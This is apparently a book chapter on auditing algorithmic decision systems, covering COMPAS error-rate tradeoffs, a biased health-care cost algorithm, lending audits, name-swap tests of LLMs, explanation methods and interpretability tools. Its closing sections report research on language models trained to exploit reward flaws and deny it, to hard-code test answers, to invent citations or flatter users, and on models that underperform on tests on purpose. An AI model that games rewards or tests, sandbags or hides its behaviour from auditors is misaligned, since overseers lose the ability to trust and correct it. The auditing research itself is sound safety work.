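Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a tool usually cannot satisfy both sides. The measures they used are connected by an equation that holds for any group of people and any tool that sorts them into higher and low risk:

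```
FPR = p/(1 - p)  ×  (1 - PPV)/PPV  ×  (1 - FNR)

p     base rate: the share of the group who reoffend
PPV   positive predictive value: of those rated higher risk, the share who reoffend
FPR   false positive rate: of those who do not reoffend, the share rated higher risk
FNR   false negative rate: of those who reoffend, the share rated low risk
```

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35, and a court uses it on 1,200 people with a base rate of reoffending of 0.5. Of the 600 who reoffend, the tool rates 65 per cent, or 390, as higher risk. Those 390 must be 60 per cent of everyone with that rating, so 650 people have it, including 260 who do not reoffend. The false positive rate is therefore 260 out of the 600 people who do not reoffend, or about 43 per cent.

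Suppose the court uses the tool on another 1,200 people, with a base rate of 0.3 and the same PPV and FNR. The tool rates 234 of the 360 people who reoffend as higher risk. It gives 390 higher-risk ratings in total, of which 156 are wrong. Because 840 people in this group do not reoffend, the false positive rate is only about 19 per cent.

Among people rated higher-risk, the same share reoffend in both groups (the tool's positive predictive value, or PPV), and the tool misses the same share of people who reoffend. Yet someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be rated higher-risk in the first group. If the groups reoffend at different rates, no tool can have the same PPV, false-alarm rate and miss rate in both, unless it makes no false alarms. In ProPublica's data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Some critics thought ProPublica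 had set the bar for "higher risk" too low, but Chouldechova also found a large imbalance in the error rates with a stricter cut-off.

The county could have removed one imbalance by accepting another. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white level, with their PPV set equal to that of white defendants, would mean missing about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who reoffend, instead of 28 per cent. A court could also equalise both error rates by setting a different cut-off for each race, but the same rating would then mean different things for Black and white defendants.

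If Northpointe had published its formula and every defendant could have worked out her own score by hand, the table would contain the same numbers, and people would still have to decide which kind of unfairness is worse. The answer depends partly on what a court does with the score. Chouldechova shows that if a higher rating leads to a longer sentence, people who would not have reoffended get longer sentences, on average, in the group with the higher false positive rate. If a higher rating leads to an offer of help, a false alarm may do little harm, and the people the tool misses have more reason to complain.

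### A health-care algorithm with the wrong target

Sometimes an outcome audit reveals a fault that almost everyone would want to fix. American health systems offer extra care to patients with complex needs, and many use commercial algorithms to help choose them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm whose inputs did not include race.

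The researchers had unusually good data from a large academic hospital. For 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients, they had the algorithm's scores, the insurance claims it used, each patient's later costs, and the hospital's records of diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings. They also knew what the developer had trained the algorithm to predict.

Among patients with the same score, Black patients were sicker than white patients. The hospital automatically put forward anyone with a score in the top 3 per cent for extra care. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia.

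The algorithm predicted how much a patient would cost, and the hospital used that prediction to measure how much care the patient needed. The predictions were accurate for both Black and white patients. At the middle score, for example, Black patients cost $5,147 the following year and white patients cost $4,995. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and discrimination may all have kept Black patients from getting care. Using predicted cost to measure need therefore underestimated how ill they were.

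To measure the problem, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those the hospital automatically put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They also trained new models in the same way on different targets, which is closer to what a developer would do. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the top 3 per cent when the target was total cost, 21.0 per cent when it was the cost of emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its top group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for the total cost model. But it was better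 at finding ill patients, since its top group had 14.8 per cent of the chronic conditions that flared up, compared with 10.5 per cent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost and health, which removed 84 per cent of the excess illness among Black patients with a given score.

The researchers could find this fault without tracing the model because they had a separate measure of health. Tracing the model might not have helped, since someone who followed every step would have seen a sound calculation of expected cost. An auditor who had only the scores and the costs would also have missed the fault. The algorithm would have passed verification but failed validation, because its specification did not suit the hospital's purpose.

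### Loans that were too profitable

Auditors of lenders also have to choose an outcome carefully, because default rates can differ between groups even if the lender treats everyone alike. A lender that held women to a stricter standard than men would approve only the safest women, who would then default less often, but a lender that applied one rule to everyone could produce a similar gap. Suppose a lender correctly estimates every applicant's risk of default and refuses anyone above 10 per cent in each of two towns. If half the borrowers it approves in the first town have a risk of 2 per cent and half have a risk of 8 per cent, 5 per cent of them will default. If every borrower it approves in the second town has a risk of 8 per cent, 8 per cent will default.

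In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) instead compared profits across groups of borrowers. A lender charges riskier borrowers more interest, so if it judges risk accurately, it should earn roughly the same return from every group. A higher return from one group suggests that the lender charged that group too much for the risk it posed.

An audit examined 79,251 three-year loans that an American online lender made in 2019. The lender's software approved and priced loans without human involvement, and it did not use race or gender. For the audit, the lender estimated borrowers' race and gender from their names and addresses. Loans to women returned 9.1 per cent a year and loans to men 8.3 per cent. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 per cent, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 per cent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. So the lender seems to have charged women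 too much, and Black borrowers and men too little. The lender's aim of earning higher returns on riskier loans doesn't explain this pattern, because Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups.

The lender withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues could not check them directly and instead trained a substitute model on the same inputs. Good data partly made up for limited access to the system in this case. They concluded that the lender's model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. Adding race and gender to the model would correct this, but American fair lending law forbids it. As with COMPAS, someone has to choose between two ideas of fairness, one requiring the lender to ignore race and gender and the other requiring its estimates to be equally accurate for everyone.

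A paired-case audit would probably have found nothing wrong at this lender. If the software ignores race and gender, two applications that differ only in the race or gender suggested by the applicant's name should get the same price.

### Two applicants who differ only in name

Paired cases are more useful for testing systems that read the whole application, including the name, as large language models do. Economists developed the method to study human employers by sending out fictitious CVs under names that suggested the applicant was Black or white. In one experiment, with around 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, the callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for applicants with white-sounding names. Similar audits of software may now have legal consequences. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and in June 2026 a federal judge ruled that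 Workday, which sells screening software, must face discrimination claims.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the method to 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. Each model received one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

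The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in about 94 per cent of the 24,024 pairs. It chose only the candidate with the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 models from 2024 or later clearly favoured white-sounding names. Seven clearly favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.61 to 3.01 points.

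Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. Their results are good evidence that the bias differs between models, but weaker evidence of a reversal over time, because only one of the 14 models dates from 2023. They also tested the models with a simple instruction they wrote themselves, while a company's hiring software might give the same model different instructions and much more information.

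How an auditor asks the question can also affect the result. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients, asking for a score, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. They planned 36 comparisons between groups in advance. One or two of these would probably look significant by chance, so they applied a stricter standard, which none of the comparisons met.

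The models always declared a tie when the four candidates in a ranking had applications that differed only in a name, a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. A tie might therefore mean that a model has no preference, that it has recognised the test, or just that it has detected that the applications are the same. Vohra and Ravikiran addressed this problem by also varying the quality of the applications, so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality. The models' answers then mentioned being tested, unprompted, only 2 per cent of the time.

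In these disguised rankings, the candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place, which was at least as large as any effect of race. The researchers also planted artificial biases in some of the data to check that they could detect them. They reliably detected the larger ones but not the smallest, so they could have missed a small bias.

The researchers nearly made a mistake themselves. When they reworded the instructions, the models seemed to become biased against Black candidates. But in that part of the study, Black and white names were on different applications. When the researchers compared Black and white names on the same applications, the effect disappeared.

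A name is also only one way to suggest someone's race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work by Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. Both the size and the direction of the bias depended on the cue. An employer's software that passes a test using names may therefore still be biased when an applicant's dialect or the name of her church suggests her race.

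### What auditors cannot see in the results

ProPublica and Northpointe both relied on arrests, but COMPAS is supposed to predict crimes. Chouldechova points out that American police cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015, so some defendants whom the table counts as not reoffending probably did reoffend. If the police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, that group's base rate will look too high compared with the other's, and some of its apparent true positives may reflect policing more than behaviour.

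Lenders' records also have gaps, because refused applicants have no repayments. Coots and colleagues could calculate profits only on loans that the lender had made, although they also had applications from later years, including refusals. Their profit test can show that the lender charged women too much, but not whether it wrongly turned women away. Paired cases can test refusals directly, but only for invented applicants. Neither method covers people who never applied, perhaps because the lender never showed them an advertisement.

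A decision can also change the outcome that the auditor later measures. Suppose a court closely supervises 100 defendants rated as higher risk, 60 of whom would otherwise have reoffended, and the supervision stops 20 of them. The auditor will count 40 who reoffended and conclude that the rating was right for 40 per cent of the defendants, when it was right for 60 per cent. More effective supervision would make the rating look even less accurate. Obermeyer and colleagues had to consider a similar problem, since extra care might have improved the health of the patients who received it, but they checked and found no sign of a large effect.

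Results alone rarely show what caused a disparity. The disparity in ProPublica's table could come from a badly chosen question on the COMPAS form, uneven policing, or differences in defendants' circumstances, and each would need a different remedy. Gao and colleagues suggest that newer models no longer favour white-sounding names because companies have changed how they train them, but they saw only the models' answers. Obermeyer and colleagues could investigate the cause further because they knew what the algorithm was trained to predict and could train new models to predict other things to see what changed.

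## Whether explanations and simple models help people find faults

An auditor who sees only a system's decisions and their outcomes usually cannot tell what caused a fault. To let people see more, researchers have proposed either using only models simple enough to read, or keeping the complex model and adding a post hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Either approach is useful for judging a system only if it helps people find faults they would otherwise miss.

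### The model that learned that asthma protects people

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. Another method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients in the data. Doctors considered pneumonia so dangerous for people with asthma that they usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment there was effective enough to produce the lower death rate. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that followed the rule that asthma lowers risk would have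 sent these patients home without the care that kept them alive.

An ordinary accuracy test could not reveal this. Researchers test a model on records kept out of the training data, but those patients had received the same intensive care. Suppose 5 per cent of asthma patients died in hospital, but 25 per cent would have died at home. The test would score a model that predicted 5 per cent well above one that predicted 25 per cent, the figure doctors needed. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the test rewards the model for learning the pattern, and that the same model would suit a health insurer, who wants to know what happens to patients under the usual care.

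The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. They could correct it in several ways, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women had also received unusually intensive treatment, for example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They therefore chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about a patient a fixed weight. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

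Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible readable model on records of 14,199 patients, with 46 facts about each. The model has a graph for each fact, showing how many points each value adds to or subtracts from the patient's risk score, and a few charts for pairs of facts. It adds up the points and converts the total into a probability. For a patient with a 10 per cent chance of dying, one extra point raises the chance to about 23 per cent. A doctor who sees from the asthma graph that the model lowers the predicted risk for asthma can flatten or redraw the graph without changing the rest of the model.

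The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, possibly for the same reason. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* suggests that the 1990s network had probably learned the same thing about chest pain. Nobody suspected it because the list of rules had exposed only a fault that the two models happened to share, and it did not mention chest pain.

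Readers still need to know enough medicine to recognise a fault. Caruana and colleagues also found that the risk jumped at age 86. They could not tell whether doctors treat older patients differently or the jump was an accident of the data. Someone who edits such a graph on a hunch could easily remove a real pattern.

### Rudin's case for models people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones. An explanation that matched the original model perfectly could replace it. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and its users cannot tell which ones.

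Her best-known example predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

```
if age 18-20 and male:                      predict arrest
else if age 21-23 and 2-3 prior offences:   predict arrest
else if more than 3 prior offences:         predict arrest
else:                                       predict no arrest
```

On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 facts. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will have at least one error.

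Nobody wrote the three rules, so this is a learned system that people can nevertheless read. The training program looks for the list with the lowest value of

```
share of past cases it gets wrong  +  λ × number of rules
```

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list can take an enormous amount of computing, but the program needed less than a minute for the Florida data.

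Rudin claims that complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones when the data form a table with meaningful columns, such as age or income. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the methods differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on the same data. Her team gained more by reading the results and correcting the problems they found in the data. Results from the pneumonia records also support her claim. On the measure used for the face classifier, where guessing scores 0.5, the readable model scored 0.857 and random forests, a much less readable method, scored 0.846.

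### Tasks with no accurate simple model

On another set of pneumonia records in the 1990s project, however, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. A more accurate readable model might have matched the network, but the project did not have one, and doctors who rely on a less accurate model will send more of the wrong patients home.

The gap is much wider for images and language, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but thinks researchers can make such models partly readable without losing accuracy. Nobody has produced a short list of rules that can translate half a million lines of code, as Claude did for Bun, or write the mathematical proofs that OpenAI released, so people who insist on a readable model currently have no system that can do these tasks.

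For a bank or a court, the choice between a simple and a complex model is less clear. Rudin's comparisons date from 2018 or earlier, and both kinds of method have changed since. She proposes that anyone who introduces an unreadable model for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate readable ones are on the same task. This seems better than assuming in advance whether readable models are as accurate, and the burden would be small compared with the harm a bad lending or bail system could do.

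A model made of readable parts can still be too large to read in full. Caruana and colleagues trained one on 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. It scored 0.7833, almost the same as the best unreadable method's 0.7835, but it had more than 4,000 terms. A doctor can understand the graph of any one term but won't look through them all, so the researchers showed the six terms that added most to a particular patient's risk. Those six leave out most of the model, but unlike most post hoc explanations, they show exactly how much each fact added to the predicted risk.

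### How LIME explains one decision

LIME is a method for explaining a single decision by any model, and it needs only black-box access. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. Suppose the bank's neural network gives the loan applicant a score of 600, and she needs 620. To keep the example small, we will explain her score with only two facts, her high card balance and her missed payment. LIME works as follows:

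1. It makes altered copies of her application, in which one or both of these problems are gone.
2. It runs each copy through the network and records the score.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is smaller if the copy differs more from her real application. Here the weight halves with each change.
4. It finds the simple formula that best fits the scores. The formula has a starting score and a fixed number of points for each change, and LIME chooses them to make the weighted total of the squared errors as small as possible.

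| Application | Network's score | Weight | Formula's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As she sent it | 600 | 1 | 595 |
| Card paid down | 640 | 1/2 | 650 |
| No missed payment | 610 | 1/2 | 620 |
| Both changes | 695 | 1/4 | 675 |

The best formula starts at 595, adds 55 points if she pays down the card, and adds 25 if she has no missed payment. LIME would therefore correctly give the card balance as the main reason for her low score. But according to the formula, she would have scored 620 and been approved if she had not missed a payment. The network would have given her 610 and refused her. In the network, the two changes add 40 and 10 points separately but 95 together. A formula that adds a fixed number of points for each change cannot represent this.

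In practice, LIME uses more facts and thousands of randomly altered copies, then limits the explanation to the most important facts. These steps add uncertainty, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a simple formula may fit badly even for cases very similar to the one it explains. They suggest measuring the fit and showing the result to the user.

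A formula that fitted perfectly could still misdescribe the computation. If two networks gave the same scores to every altered copy, LIME would explain them in the same way, even if they worked differently. Rudin describes a more misleading case, in which a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, without data on race. Because race is correlated with both, a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race. That rule would misdescribe how the original model made its predictions.

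### Finding the snow behind the wolf

An imperfect explanation may still point to a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The program was 94 per cent accurate on test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". On web pages about the two subjects, it was only 57 per cent accurate. A version trained without many of these misleading words was 89 per cent accurate on the original test but 69 per cent accurate on the web pages, an improvement of 12 percentage points.

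"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier deliberately trained badly to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Twenty-seven graduate students saw ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, and ten of the students said they trusted it. After they saw which parts of each picture LIME had highlighted, only three still trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25.

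This is good evidence that explanations can help, but the conditions were favourable. All the students had taken a course in machine learning, and snow is easy to see once someone highlights it. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports tests of explanation methods on models that researchers had trained to rely on a misleading signal. The methods could expose a visible signal if the user already knew about it, but they did not reliably expose unknown ones. A user study in which only some of the practitioners knew about possible signals beforehand also cast doubt on the methods. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and reaches a more favourable conclusion about some methods. The bank's auditor would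 usually be looking for unknown faults, so he should not take an ordinary-looking explanation as evidence that there are none.

### Explanations that ignored the model

Saliency maps, another common type of explanation, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two tests of whether such maps depend on the model at all.

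One test replaced the model's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back. This destroyed what the model had learned, so a map that explained the model should have changed greatly. The other test shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new model to memorise the shuffled labels. Its maps should have differed from those of a model trained on the correct labels.

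Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps barely changed even when all the model's weights were random. Their maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, as an edge detector does without using any model. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. For some methods, the numbers in the map changed a lot but the picture still looked similar, so a person comparing the maps by eye might have missed the difference.

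Later researchers found that whether a method passes the test depends on the images and the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version. Researchers still use the original approach, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). A map that passes depends on the model in some way but may still misdescribe it. People can also manipulate explanations to make them misleading.

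### Whether people judge better

Someone who reads an explanation may feel better informed, predict the model's answers more accurately, or catch more of its mistakes. Researchers have to measure these effects separately, because one can occur without the others. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), for example, asks participants to forecast bicycle demand with a model's help, and also tests whether they know how the model works and where it performs badly.

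*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people, with hypotheses registered in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some participants saw its formula. Everyone who had the model saw the same predictions for the apartments used in the main comparisons.

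In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting the model's output. They also reported slightly more confidence in the model than people who had the eight-fact model without its formula. But they did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, although they would have done better if they had.

The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because its formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with any version of the model made worse estimates than people without one. Among those with a model, people who saw the formula did worse than those who did not.

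A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave similar results. In the third, 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula were no longer worse at correcting mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, those who saw the formula were again worse, but the difference largely disappeared when a message warned participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The formula had probably drawn their attention away from the apartment.

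The participants were online workers without special training. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that they used the formula themselves to work out which apartments the model would overprice. Similarly, researchers in the pneumonia case found the asthma rule while studying the model. A readable model may be very useful to someone searching it for faults but distract someone deciding one case after another.

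### When the explanation itself is wrong

Post hoc explanations also vary in accuracy. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this affects people's understanding. They showed 200 participants wavy lines that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each line contained a peak or a valley that determined its class, hidden among similar random bumps. The explanation was a highlighted region, which covered all of the right part of the line for one group and 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it for the others.

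Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

| Overlap with the right part | Average correct predictions | People who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

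Explanations that were 70 or 55 per cent accurate clearly hurt performance, but the results were inconclusive on whether 85 per cent accuracy was worse than 100. Even with perfect highlighting, many people did little better than guessing. Of the 23 people in that group who predicted at least 80 per cent of the answers, only 12 could describe the rule, while nine described a wrong one and two described none.

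People's sense of understanding was a poor guide to how well they could predict the AI. In the two groups given the least accurate explanations, 40 and 37 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, yet nobody in either group predicted more than 75 per cent of its answers. In the group given perfect explanations, 59 per cent agreed. The study used a simulated AI that never made a mistake, so it shows how well people learned to predict the AI, but not whether they would notice it going wrong.

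Studies of language models have tested this more directly, because these models can write out reasons for their answers. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read reasoning that sometimes contained planted errors. Their trust depended most on whether they agreed with the model's answer. Participants who noticed an error trusted the model much less, but those who missed it trusted the model almost as much as when the reasoning was sound. Missing steps were the hardest errors to spot.

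*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compares several explanation formats. The format that people rated most helpful also led them to accept more wrong answers, with odds 1.7 times as high as for the format they rated second. For example, if 40 per cent of people accepted a wrong answer with the second format, just over half would accept it with the first. People judged answers more accurately with the second format than with no explanation, but a company that chose formats by how much users liked them could pick the first, more harmful one.

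Some people hardly read explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), some participants looked at them for only a few seconds and missed an attention test hidden inside, though the researchers later decided they had hidden it too well. Explanations may also add little to what people can work out for themselves. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) analyses a study in which people judged whether reviews were positive or negative, and finds that this was true of most types of explanation. It recommends first testing people without explanations, so that designers can choose explanations that supply what those people lack.

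## Looking inside a learned model

LIME needs only a model's inputs and outputs, but an auditor with white-box access can also read the numbers the model computes in between. Interpretability researchers have built tools for interpreting these numbers. Since 2025 they have also tested the tools on models with known faults, to see whether auditors who look inside a model catch more faults than those who only ask it questions.

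### Activations, probes and features

When the bank's network scores an applicant, each of its 128 units produces a number called its activation. The activations differ between applications, though the weights stay the same. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes many activations for every token at every layer. Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers with 8,192 activations each, or about 655,000 per token.

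A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations. Suppose the bank's engineer wants to know whether the activations can be used to tell which applicants are over 60, although the form doesn't ask for age. She takes 1,000 past customers whose ages the bank knows, runs their applications through the network and records the 64 activations in the second layer. She chooses a weight for each activation, and an offset, so that the total is positive for customers over 60 and negative for the rest as often as possible. If the probe also sorts customers outside the original 1,000 correctly, the activations contain information about age.

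A probe might detect age even if the network does not use it. Older people have often spent longer in their jobs and at their addresses, and the form asks about both, so a probe could probably detect age in many networks trained on these facts. To find out whether the network uses this information, the engineer has to alter the activations in the direction that the probe associates with age and see whether the score changes. Even if it does, she may have altered what the network computes from years in the job rather than an estimate of age.

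A probe can only answer a question that somebody thought to ask. When researchers don't know what to look for, they often use a sparse autoencoder. This is a second neural network that rewrites a model's activations as a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. Researchers call each entry in the longer list a feature. Training roughly minimises

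```
error in rebuilding the activations  +  λ × number of features in use
```

Suppose a model has only two activations, and the autoencoder has three features: A stands for the pattern (1, 0), B for (0, 1) and C for (1, 1). The autoencoder could rebuild the activations (3, 3) exactly as 3A + 3B or as 3C. Training favours 3C because it uses one feature instead of two. A researcher, or more often another language model, then looks at the texts on which C is most active and, if they are all about regulation, labels C "regulation".

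That label is a guess, and it may hold only for texts like the ones she looked at. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that seemed to represent refusing a request. Researchers had found it in a model's activations on chat conversations, but it did not carry over when the same model read ordinary web pages.

### A blind test with a hidden objective

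In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, described a blind auditing game. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to deny doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about this objective.

Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to bring the behaviour out. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points to the difference in access: a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only send prompts and read replies did not.

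The game is good evidence that more access helps, but it can't show which kind of access made the difference. The unsuccessful team lacked both the weights and the training data. The data included documents about the flaws that the model exploited, so a team could in principle have found the objective by searching them, without examining the model's activations. Also, only one team had black-box access, and it may have been unlucky. In a later game, auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests, which gives some support to the idea that such access is not enough.

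Researchers can't repeat a game with people who already know the answer, so to compare tools properly, researchers need many models with different faults and an auditor who starts fresh each time.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B and used an AI agent as the auditor. They made four versions for each behaviour, 56 models in all. The versions differ in whether the model learned the behaviour from example conversations or from documents describing it, and in how firmly it denies the behaviour when asked.

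Some of the behaviours show up in almost any conversation. One model always flatters the user, another becomes much more peppy as the conversation goes on, and another tries to make the user emotionally attached to it. Others appear only in particular situations. One model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, one gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and one invents citations when asked for sources on AI safety. Another, when given an impossible programming problem, writes code that just returns the answers needed to pass the tests.

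The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It was told that the model under audit had a planted behaviour, but not what the behaviour was. It could chat with that model within a fixed budget, and then made ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any guess matched the planted behaviour. They ran 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
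|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| White-box steering towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of replying in a chat. This may bring out information that would not appear in its replies as an assistant. The helper model wrote many different openings, ran them all and gave the agent the results. These methods count as black-box because they use only inputs and outputs, although many chat products don't allow any of them.

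The five white-box tools, which included sparse autoencoders and tools that alter activations to change the model's answers, gave mixed results. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and denied it less firmly, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models that had learned from example conversations, they made little difference. On the models that denied their behaviour most firmly, the agent did between 3 and 4 percentage points worse with these tools than with chat alone. This group was the hardest, and the best tool of any kind added only 2.1 points.

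A white-box tool could still help a lot in a particular case. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent identified this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about policy. Text completion with a helper model did better still, succeeding in 15. For the model that favoured Anthropic researchers, none of the white-box tools helped, while writing the user's side of the conversation exposed the behaviour in at least 14 of 16 attempts.

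Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal good evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, and it never tried text completion in two-thirds of the attempts that offered it without a helper. A tool could also distract the agent. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent wasted time investigating. At other times the agent missed what a clue meant. On the model that wrote code to fool tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

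So the low scores partly reflect the limits of Haiku 4.5, and a more capable auditor might use the same tools better. The scores also depend on how the researchers made the models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models with planted clinical biases. Black-box audits succeeded more often on models that more readily put their bias into words, with a correlation of 0.79. Nobody knows which of these artificial models most resembles a real one with a serious hidden fault.

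*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes retraining a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples, which can make a hidden behaviour appear even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. The method worked in controlled settings, but nobody has yet compared it with other auditing methods. Theory shows that no feasible inspection can rule out every behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a model.

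### Behaviours that nobody planted

A planted behaviour may be unusually easy to detect by looking inside the model. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested white-box tools on odd behaviour that no one had planted.

In one of their examples, Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, was explaining animation code that contains a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 replies, for instance giving it as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 replies. It had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

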